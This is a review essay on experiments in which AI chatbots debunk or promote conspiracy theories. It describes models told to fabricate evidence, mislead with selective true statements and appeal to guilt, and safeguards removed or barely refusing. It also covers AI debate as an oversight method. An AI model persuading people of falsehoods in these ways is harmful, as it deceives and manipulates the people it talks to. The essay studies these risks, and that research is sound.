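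The Chinese result has some limits. Most of the outcomes were appointments, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine by the end of the two weeks. The control parents got no extra contact, so a text message with a booking link might have worked as well. Still, an increase of 5 percentage points in two weeks is considerable where parents mostly pay for the vaccine themselves.

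### Judging news without the chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for four weeks to test whether talking to a debunking chatbot teaches them to spot new false claims or only that one claim is false. Of the 105 participants they recruited, 67 finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated, discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Then they judged new items on their own.

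With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points, and people who were wrong at first changed their answer in 81 per cent of the conversations. But participants do not seem to have become more skilled themselves. At the start of the last session, before any help that day, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the study. The decline was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty range ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so a meaningful improvement is unlikely.

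When participants judged new items alone, straight after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. The drop was statistically significant and came almost entirely from participants taking fabricated items to be real. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to rely on the chatbot and stopped looking carefully. That may be right, but every participant used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether accuracy would have fallen without it. Boredom or harder items in the last session could also have lowered the scores, and the researchers mention fatigue. The study is therefore better evidence that the conversations built no skill than that they damaged it.

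Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply elsewhere. Part of the task was spotting AI-generated pictures, which has little to do with weighing evidence for a conspiracy theory, and the chatbot was meant to correct people rather than teach them. In an exploratory analysis, participants whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did better on fabricated items when they later worked alone, although the questions did not help during the conversation. The numbers were small and the questioning was not randomized, but giving people the answer and training them to find it may well require different chatbots.

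It is easier to show that people learn about a single subject than that their judgement improves on new ones. In the Chinese trial, parents given the chatbot became better at recognising false rumours about the HPV vaccine, by about 0.3 points on a four-point test. The follow-up to the first Trump shooting is still the most hopeful evidence that better judgement carries over to new subjects, but the Kirk follow-up did not find the same effect for the church attack.

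### Outside the laboratory

Even paid participants sometimes abandoned the conversation. In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 39 and 33 parents in the two chatbot groups started the session but gave no final rating, compared with 9 in the group reading government material. *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes an earlier study in which climate sceptics moved towards the scientific consensus after talking to a chatbot but were disappointed with the experience. Such people may not come back for a second conversation.

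Rabb and colleagues say a central challenge is getting believers to engage with a debunking chatbot, and they suggest that recommendations from people believers trust might help. They also warn that believers may think the chatbot is part of the conspiracy, and they propose being open about its purpose and instructions.

The Chinese trial shows that take-up can be high when the invitation comes from an institution people already deal with. Class teachers recruited the parents, and 3,304 of 3,894 joined. Records confirm that 81 per cent of the chatbot group in the final analysis used it, typically once and for about three minutes. But most of these parents already favoured vaccination, and a teacher's invitation to discuss whether the government staged a shooting would probably be less welcome.

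Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, tested headlines rather than conversations. They had a language model reword the headlines of climate science articles to suit sceptical readers without making them inaccurate. In an experiment with 2,000 people on a simulated social media page, the reworded headlines attracted more bookmarks and upvotes, especially from the most sceptical participants. Those who engaged with the articles as a result moved closer to the scientific consensus.

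People who consult a chatbot on their own will usually get one that has no instructions to debunk anything. In the trial by Remshard and colleagues, participants began the conversations themselves, and those who used the ordinary chatbot ranked climate actions about as accurately as people who had received no help. The gains in the other trials came from chatbots whose instructions the researchers had written for the purpose, so those gains can't simply be credited to chatbots in general.

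Ordinary chatbots also make mistakes. HealthDay (2026) reports an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots health questions prone to misinformation. Two experts judged 49.6 per cent of the answers problematic, including 19.6 per cent that were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. None produced a fully accurate list of references.

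These figures don't measure the error rate of a typical health conversation today. The auditors chose subjects on which misinformation is common, and they tested the chatbots in February 2025, so the results may not hold for later models. The chatbots did well on vaccines, where they can draw on a large and settled body of research. That fits with the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, in which a clinician checked 50 of the chatbot's evidence-based responses and found all of them accurate.

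Recent events are a harder case, even for a chatbot set up by researchers. Costello and colleagues disclose that in 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations did not materially change the immediate results, since only seven involved people classed as conspiracy believers. But a chatbot that denies a widely reported killing could easily make a suspicious person think there is a cover-up.

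## Do these dialogues work through evidence?

Suppose two people stop believing that the moon landings were fake after talking to a chatbot. One has learned that a rod along the top edge held the flag out, and she finds this more convincing than the idea that the landings were filmed in a studio. The other thinks computers have no opinions and so must be right. Both would have the same result in a trial, but the second person might have given up a true belief just as readily.

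If most participants resemble the first person, the conversations look like rational persuasion. If the chatbot instead changes minds through flattery, pressure or misplaced trust in machines, it achieves a good result by a bad method, which could also be used to cause harm.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to find out why these dialogues work. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 American adults (1,297 in an earlier preprint) talked with OpenAI's GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of the conversation. One closely copied the 2024 treatment, and each of the other seven changed one feature of it.

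| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 |
| Disclosed aim | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Debate | They told participants that they would be debating the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Inform | They told the AI to give accurate information instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 |
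| Short replies | They told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 137 | 13.8 |
| No facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| General statement | They left the participant's own evidence out of the statement to be rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| Earlier rating | They asked for the first rating before participants elaborated on their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |

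Only the version without facts differed clearly from the baseline. When the researchers told the model to inform rather than persuade, it made far less effort to build rapport, yet belief fell as much as before, so warmth and flattery don't seem to be essential. The model also doesn't seem to persuade people by overwhelming them with text, since conversations with short replies averaged 588 words, against 1,226 in the baseline, and worked at least as well.

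However, the experiment could have missed moderate differences, because each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least about six or seven points, more than half of the baseline effect. The result for the disclosed aim is the least certain. Belief fell 1.8 points less than in the baseline, but the uncertainty range runs from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more, so disclosure may have made no difference or removed as much as half of the effect.

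The disclosure was also incomplete. In all eight versions, the instructions asked participants to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", so those in the disclosed version read this along with the warning that the AI would try to persuade them. The experiment shows that people can change their minds when they know the AI's aim, but it doesn't show what happens when they think the AI is partisan.

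### Persuasion without facts

In the version without facts, the researchers forbade the model to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or any other strategy based on reasons, but still required it to make clear that it thought the theory was false. Belief fell by 3.8 points, which was 7.2 points (uncertainty range 2.8 to 11.4) less than in the baseline after adjusting for people's first ratings. Some of that drop is probably drift, because people who had an unrelated conversation in the second experiment lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.4 points from the drop in both versions leaves the version without facts with about a quarter of the baseline effect.

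When GPT-4 could not use arguments, it told stories and appealed to people's feelings. It compared the Kennedy assassination to a magic trick that loses its sparkle once you know how it works. It asked a participant who thought the US government had orchestrated the 9/11 attacks to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, and suggested that letting go of unsupported claims was a way to respect the dead. That comes close to using guilt. The participant's rating was 60 both before and after the conversation.

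Other participants changed their minds much more. One person's belief in a UFO cover-up fell from 85 to 10 after a conversation with GPT-4 about how stories get exaggerated as they are retold, and another's belief that 5G caused COVID-19 fell from 75 to 20. The researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, so they don't show how often such large changes happened. Among participants who started above the midpoint, 5.7 per cent ended below it, compared with 16.5 per cent in the baseline.

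Emotional manipulation may still work, since GPT-4 was following an awkward instruction and a model trained to exploit people's emotions might do much better. The instruction also kept GPT-4 from discussing the evidence that participants had just set out. About 24 per cent of those who explained their reaction complained that it had wandered off topic or engaged only superficially, compared with 4 per cent in the other versions. One wrote that it "didn't really address my questions". Some of the lost effect may therefore be due to the model ignoring what people said rather than to the missing facts.

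Costello and colleagues accept that the instruction removed several things at once, including specific facts, citations and precision. It also ruled out reasoning. The experiment supports the view that a large effect needs some combination of relevant facts and arguments, but it doesn't show which part matters most.

### One message instead of a conversation

The second experiment tested whether people need a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 903 believers to a three-round dialogue with GPT-5.2 (a newer OpenAI model), to a single message that the model wrote in response to their reasons, or to a chat about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat.

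Compared with the unrelated chat, the single message had about 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, with an uncertainty range from 58 to 101 per cent. Someone who reads one message can't form a relationship with the chatbot, and the chatbot can't wear down their objections, so social pressure is unlikely to be the main cause. The result is also a reason to doubt that back-and-forth argument is what makes AI persuasive, though the dialogue may add something.

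### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

People might still defer to the AI because they think machines are impartial or know everything. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Esther Boissin and colleagues tested this with 955 people. Each person described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific idea about disease, then had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers randomly varied whether they introduced GPT-4o as an AI or an expert, and whether it wrote in a conversational, human-like tone.

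Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in the other ideas by about 6. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. The preprint, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, concludes that the AI "succeeds by generating compelling messages".

The "expert" label was only partly convincing. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent later described the speaker as human, and 21 per cent mentioned that it might have been an AI. More importantly, people tend to trust experts too, so the experiment compared one credible source with another. It shows that the dialogues don't need the AI label to work, but people may still have deferred to whoever they thought was speaking. Boissin told Dolan that the result does not mean source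 effects never matter, and that her team plans to test an AI that people have reason to distrust.

Other evidence suggests that the source matters somewhat. Costello and colleagues pooled three of their experiments, with 2,594 people, and compared participants by how much they said they trusted AI. The conversations lowered belief by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust and by 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so something else about people who trust AI more may explain the difference.

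Perceived bias can weaken the effect, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. The stronger of the experiment's two treatments lowered people's ratings of the model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and reduced their general trust in chatbots. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) go further than Boissin's team and conclude that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI".

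It is reasonable to take the source into account, for example by becoming warier on learning that an adviser is partisan. Trust is a problem when it has no basis, and the baseline conversations gave people some cause for misplaced trust, because the researchers called the AI neutral while instructing it to change people's minds. The version that disclosed this aim is reassuring, since it suggests that most of the effect remains when people know what the AI is trying to do.

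### Did people weigh the evidence?

The researchers also had a language model rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 strategies, such as building rapport and presenting conflicting evidence, which they sorted into five groups. Belief fell more when the message relied more on factual rebuttal (about 4.9 points per standard deviation) or on sources and experts (3.2 points). Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no detectable difference. These are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign strategies within each version.

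In a finer analysis, another model extracted about 58,000 factual claims from the two experiments, and the researchers sorted them by type. Across 1,963 conversations, each additional specific factual claim made essentially no difference to how far belief fell (−0.003 points, with a range from −0.10 to 0.09). Belief fell 1.5 points further for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of logical inferences, such as the inference that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years.

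That result gives modest support to the view that people were reasoning, because a participant can judge the point about secrecy on the spot but has to take a figure for the temperature of the steel in the Twin Towers on trust. But the result is fragile. The association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted inferences instead of measuring their share.

Facts seem to be necessary, but adding more of them doesn't seem to help. Costello and colleagues suggest that the dialogues work because the AI finds the right counterevidence for each person. They may instead work because a few confident specifics are enough to make the AI sound knowledgeable. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and only in the first is the person weighing evidence.

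Participants' own explanations suggest that the dialogues work through evidence. Those whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. But people often don't know why they changed their minds, and they may prefer to credit good evidence rather than a confident tone because it is more flattering.

None of this shows that anyone checked a claim. The baseline conversations contained about 26 factual claims each. If they lasted as long as those in the 2024 study, participants had less than 20 seconds per claim, including time to read and reply. Some wanted to check the claims but felt they couldn't, including one unpersuaded participant who wrote, "I wanted their sources."

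For persuasion to be rational, people only need to be able to check the claims. Requiring them to verify everything would be too strict, because hardly anyone does that with a doctor or a newspaper. An AI that cites its sources makes checking easier, since a named document is easier to check than an unsourced number. But citations also lend authority, so the link between citations and belief change could reflect either good reasoning or deference.

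### Were the facts accurate and fairly chosen?

The claim analysis did not measure accuracy. The researchers told the extracting model to collect claims "regardless of whether they are true or false", then classified them by type. The small fact-check of the 2024 conversations is some reassurance, but it covered an earlier study and an older model.

Nobody measured whether the AI's selection of facts was balanced. In the baseline version, the AI had the one-sided task of showing that the theory was unsupported. It is somewhat reassuring that belief fell as much in another version, where the AI was told to inform people by giving the key evidence and explaining which claims were true or false. Perhaps a fair summary persuades as well as a one-sided case, but nobody rated those summaries for fairness either.

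The results for less clear-cut theories are a reason for caution. Costello and colleagues had a web-searching AI label each participant's theory, and it judged just over 70 per cent in each experiment to be false or mostly false. In the second experiment, the dialogue lowered belief in these theories by 14.0 points relative to the unrelated chat, compared with 13.2 points for all theories. By rough arithmetic, belief in the remaining theories fell by about 11 points in that experiment and only about 5 points in the first.

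Most of the remaining theories were partly true, so some loss of confidence may have been justified, and the labels could be wrong. Still, if people responded only to the balance of evidence, belief in the more plausible theories should have fallen much less. It fell much less in the first experiment, but the difference was less clear in the second.

The experiments also leave open whether false facts would have worked as well as true ones. The version without facts removed nearly all specific claims, true and false, so its weak effect isn't evidence that plausible false claims would fail. An invented engineering report reads much like a real one to a participant who doesn't look anything up. Testing whether false facts persuade as well requires a model that argues for something false, which other researchers have since tried.

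## Does AI persuade for falsehood as well as for truth?

One reason to expect persuasive AI to do more good than harm is that true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones, so whoever argues for the truth, human or AI, should have the stronger case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set out this argument in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and cite research suggesting that people are less gullible than most of us assume and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. If this is right, a model's persuasive skill would mostly help people argue for true claims and would be much less useful for spreading false ones.

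A liar, however, has more material to choose from. Someone arguing honestly that the moon landings happened can use only what is true, while someone arguing that they were faked can use every true fact that looks suspicious and make up the rest. For example, the liar can invent an engineer who confessed to building the film set, and a listener who can't check this during the conversation has to judge it mostly by how plausible it sounds. The two tendencies might also cancel out, leaving AI about equally persuasive for truth and falsehood.

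Researchers decide between these possibilities by looking for a truth advantage, meaning how much more effective persuasion is towards accurate beliefs than towards false ones. The debunking trials could not measure this because the AI nearly always argued for the accurate side.

### The same conversation in both directions

Costello and colleagues had a model argue against conspiracy theories in some conversations and for them (which they call "bunking") in others. They reported three experiments in January 2026. Their July 2026 version has four, with 3,996 American adults in total, and gives slightly different figures.

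Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI classifier checked that the description sounded uncertain, and the researchers kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 on the 100-point scale. They then randomly assigned these people to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of the theory. If the models had argued against the theory with believers and for it with sceptics, the researchers could not have told whether a difference in results came from the direction of the argument or from the people.

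In three of the four experiments, the researchers told the model to make the most compelling case it could, to argue like a confident expert, and to persist if the person tried to change the subject. They also gave it explicit permission to invent evidence. The debunking model had the same instructions, except that it was told to argue the opposite side.

The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had trained to refuse as few requests as possible. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and the corresponding changes were a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant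 in either experiment, so the researchers found no advantage for truth.

OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, the modified model tried to do so in 97 per cent of conversations, and when told to debunk one, it tried in 98 per cent. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. In the January figures, it was 1.8 points less effective at this than the modified model, but the difference was not significant.

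In one conversation from the first experiment, the modified GPT-4o talked to a participant who was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model immediately cited "classified documents" and laboratories that had supposedly found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air, then claimed that the spraying damaged people's health and the environment. By the end, the participant was 99 per cent confident and wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change". The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and a 50-point rise was unusual.

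### How equal were the two effects?

The two effects did not differ significantly, but this does not show that they were equal. By rough arithmetic from the January figures, the first experiment is compatible with anything from a truth advantage of about one point to a falsehood advantage of about four points.

None of the four experiments included a group that talked to the AI about something unrelated, so the researchers could not subtract any drift in the ratings. If people's ratings would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as they did after the unrelated chat in *Just the Facts*, the effects in the first experiment would be 15.0 points up and 10.7 points down, and falsehood would look somewhat stronger. If ratings would have drifted up instead, truth would look stronger. Drift does not affect the 25.7-point gap between the two groups, which is good evidence that the AI could push people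 a long way in whichever direction the researchers chose.

The study also uses conspiracy theories as an imperfect stand-in for false claims. Participants' choices included the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains unsettled, and the classifier accepted loosely related subjects such as sightings of mythical animals. Because participants had to pick something they were unsure about, they may have avoided the most absurd theories. A truth advantage might be larger for plainly false claims.

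The results for individual topics don't settle this, because the groups were small. Among the 43 people who discussed whether 9/11 was an inside job, debunking lowered belief by 26.0 points and bunking raised it by 19.2. Among the 56 who discussed the manipulation of American elections, bunking raised belief by 13.6 points, and debunking lowered it by 5.6, which was not statistically significant. For the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which 178 people chose, the two effects were almost the same size.

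Equal averages can also hide differences between people. In all three experiments in the January analysis, debunking worked less well relative to bunking for participants who already tended to believe in conspiracies. If this pattern is real, the gap between the two is largest for the people who most need a correction. How much people trusted AI beforehand made no consistent difference.

### Who changed their minds completely?

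Very large changes were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of people who talked to the debunking model and 8 per cent of those who talked to the bunking model. Small and moderate shifts were more common after bunking. Many people seem to have concluded after bunking that their theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to give theirs up almost entirely.

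Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes, but say this needs more research. They looked at the distribution only after seeing the results, and the starting scores may partly explain it. The debunking group began at 55 on average, slightly above the midpoint, so its scores had a little more room to fall than a similar group's would have had to rise.

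Participants also rated the bunking model more favorably. In the January figures for the first experiment, its arguments scored 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for the debunking model's. Participants said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale) and found it more collaborative. Trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after bunking conversations and by 0.37 after debunking ones. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, although the difference in trust was only just significant.

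This may be because participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the debunking model challenged their judgement while the bunking model flattered it. A conspiracy theory is also likely to contain more surprises than the official account. Either way, the ratings suggest that people may not notice when an AI is misleading them. Participants rated the two models about equally unbiased, even though a consent form had warned them that the information might not be accurate. A company choosing between the two models by how much users liked them would have picked the one that argued for the conspiracy.

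### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers again used the standard GPT-4o but no longer allowed it to invent evidence. They told it to be both accurate and persuasive, and that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". These instructions applied whichever side it was arguing.

The table combines the July figures for belief with accuracy scores from the January version. For the scores, an AI system with live web access rated each of the model's 95,705 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

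| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after bunking (points) | Fall in belief after debunking (points) | Accuracy of bunking claims | Accuracy of debunking claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 4.55 | 10.98 | 90 | 91 |

The constraint made the bunking model's claims almost as accurate as the debunking model's and cut the bunking model's effect on belief by more than half. Debunking was about as effective as before. The 6.4-point difference between the two directions is the clearest truth advantage in the study.

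Part of the difference between bunking and debunking arose because the model did not always argue for the conspiracy when instructed to. In the January analysis, GPT-4o complied in 85 per cent of the bunking conversations and 99 per cent of the debunking ones. The researchers read 60 of the non-compliant bunking conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it introduced accurate information. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, which reduced the bunking average.

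By rough arithmetic, belief rose by about 8 points in the conversations where the model complied. If 85 per cent of conversations raise belief by 8 points and 15 per cent lower it by 14, the average rise is just under 5. The January version describes the effect in the conversations where the model complied as 67 per cent smaller than in the second experiment. But 8 is about 67 per cent of the second experiment's 11.9 points, so the effect was probably 67 per cent as large, not 67 per cent smaller.

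Costello and colleagues compared these bunking conversations only with debunking conversations in which the model would also have agreed to argue for the theory. Otherwise, the bunking group would presumably have lost its least defensible theories while the debunking group kept them. In this comparison, the truth advantage was 3.2 points, with an uncertainty range from 0.2 to 6.1. So roughly half of the original 6.4 points came from the model's failure to stick to its task, and the other half came from true material making a weaker case for a conspiracy theory than for rejecting it. The hopeful argument predicted the second half, which is small and uncertain.

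The researchers registered no separate analysis plan for the third experiment and call its results exploratory. Its participants were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two. Comparisons between experiments are therefore riskier than comparisons between the two directions of persuasion within one experiment, although the debunking effect was stable across experiments, which suggests that the samples responded similarly.

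### Misleading people with true statements

Even a truthful bunking model raised belief. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means using true statements selectively to create a false impression. For example, a model might mention that a government really did run secret experiments on its citizens in the 1950s and leave the listener to draw conclusions about a different programme today. A test of deception that checks each claim separately would not catch this.

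The January version has some further evidence that bunking doesn't depend on false claims. In the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate on average, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The first figure is practically the same as the average for all bunking conversations in that experiment.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the truth constraint worked by stopping the model from lying. If the model had persuaded people mainly by lying, the most accurate conversations in the first experiment should have been much less persuasive than the rest. But the researchers could not randomly assign accuracy within an experiment, so those conversations may have covered theories with more real evidence. The constraint may also have made GPT-4o more balanced, so that it volunteered facts against its own case. Testing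 an instruction that required accuracy but forbade any concession to the other side would help separate these explanations.

GPT-4o could avoid many of its false claims when instructed to. Its accuracy score rose from 77 to 90 without any new training, so Costello and colleagues infer that the earlier falsehoods were not simply mistakes. The instruction won't stop someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory, because they will leave it out. The researchers present it as a proof of concept, and it would be most useful to a company that controls the instructions its own chatbot receives.

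### Could a correction undo the damage?

Everyone who had talked to the bunking model received a correction before leaving. They first read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to find and rebut each false claim. Afterward, they believed the theory less than they had at the start, by 5.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second.

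This is encouraging, but the circumstances were about as favourable as possible. The correction came within minutes, the corrector had exact information about what the first model had said and been told to do, and the notice told participants that they had probably heard falsehoods. Someone who hears a false story from a chatbot at home will rarely have any of these advantages. The study also cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the second conversation.

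The study also doesn't show how long an induced belief lasts. The researchers measured belief only during the session. Measuring it weeks later would have meant leaving participants misinformed, which would have been hard to justify. The effects of debunking can last for two months, but there is no comparable figure for bunking, so the two may be equally effective at first but have quite different effects a month later. False beliefs could fade faster as people run into contrary evidence, or they could last because hardly anyone looks for it.

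### Newer models and public posts

By 2026, GPT-4o was no longer a leading model. The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to talk with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or xAI's Grok 4, which argued either for or against the participant's theory. The models had their developers' usual safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence, as in the first two experiments. They wrote around 2,580 words per conversation, about twice as much as the standard GPT-4o had, and the typical conversation took nearly ten minutes instead of five or six.

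A model with safeguards may decline to argue for a conspiracy theory, which would complicate the comparison. The main analysis counts everyone by the group they were assigned to, whether or not the model followed its instructions. If a model raised belief by 12 points in half of its bunking conversations but argued against the theory in the other half, lowering belief by 12, its average effect would be zero, the same as that of a model that couldn't persuade anyone. The researchers therefore scored separately whether the model had tried to persuade in the assigned direction and whether it had explicitly declined. A model that declines and one that tries but fails to persuade both have small average effects, but the first model's effect is small because of a safeguard, which somebody could remove, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o.

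The fourth experiment also looked at what people might say in public. Before the conversation, each participant wrote a post about the theory as if for social media and rated how likely they would be to share it, and afterwards they wrote and rated another. Five AI models that did not know which conversation the person had had scored each post from 0 (against the conspiracy) to 100 (for it). The researchers subtracted 50 from that score and multiplied the result by the likelihood of sharing. A post with a score of 80 that its author had a 40 per cent chance of sharing thus counts as

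(80 − 50) × 0.4 = 12,

and an equally strong post against the theory counts as −12.

People can believe a conspiracy theory but keep quiet about it for fear of looking foolish, so this measure is closer than a belief rating to the harm people worry about. It still does not measure that harm directly, because nobody published anything and people may be bolder when the audience is imaginary. The AI raters and a human coder agreed on whether a post was for or against the conspiracy theory in 87 per cent of a sample of 150.

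### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

If false claims helped models persuade, then making a model more persuasive might make it less accurate. The largest test of this, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), had 19 models talk with 76,977 people and argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues. An AI model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

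Most claims were accurate, with 81 per cent scoring above 50 out of 100. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
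| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

For the second row, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the persuading model produced at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Nobody told the system to prefer false claims, but it tended to pick replies that contained slightly more of them.

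Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers tried, but it made the most persuasive models considerably less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments, accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent. The likely reason is that the models made more claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise, and a model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of good evidence.

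The combination that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0 per cent inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive version would hear six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for the average participant.

The inaccurate claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than the cause of the persuasion. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts, and if anything slightly less so (0.7 points, not significant). However, its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so this tested only a small increase in inaccuracy. Comparing all the conditions gives stronger evidence.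 After controlling for the total number of claims a model made, the researchers found no positive association between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion.

In the table of bunking results, GPT-4o's debunking claims had accuracy scores of 79, 89 and 91 in the first three experiments, while their effect on belief stayed between 11 and 13 points. The less accurate debunking claims were no more persuasive. Only the bunking model lost much of its effect when its claims became more accurate.

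The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations improved accuracy without making the models less persuasive. Results for the most advanced models depend on how each company trains them, and GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of the much older GPT-3.5. The trade-off may also not apply to conspiracy theories. In the political experiments, each extra claim was associated with slightly more persuasion, but in *Just the Facts* the number of specific facts made no difference.

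People often cite this study alongside another large one from 2025, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, in which chatbots tried to persuade voters to support election candidates. According to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those promoting right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than those promoting left-leaning ones, across countries and models. This finding compares political sides, not more and less persuasive models. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that neither study claims inaccurate information persuades better.

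Vargiu and Nai note that the inaccuracies appeared "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". In the bunking study, a similar instruction nearly closed the gap between the two sides. Such instructions may work better for famous conspiracy theories, which have many rebuttals in the model's training data, than for election campaigns, where the facts are newer and the sources disagree.

### When two AIs argue opposite sides

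In all of these experiments, people heard one side at a time. In AI debate, by contrast, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a less knowledgeable judge. The AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

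In the best-known test, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a model argue over questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent with neither the story nor a debate. AI judges did so 76 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model found most convincing.

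In the debates, extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, as the hopeful argument predicts. The first two bunking experiments found no such advantage. The debates differed from those conversations in several ways that would favour the truth. An opponent could point out a misleading quotation immediately, whereas the participant talking about chemtrails heard no reply until the experiment was over. The judge could see which quotations were real. Each question also had a right answer in the text, and the judge's only job was to find it, whereas a person discussing a conspiracy theory may have reasons for wanting it to be true.

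Later work suggests that the benefit is smaller and less general. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported, also in 2024, that stronger debaters made AI judges more accurate, but by less than earlier studies found. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently produce better answers than the judge gave alone. This suggests that debate helps mainly by giving the judge facts it lacks.

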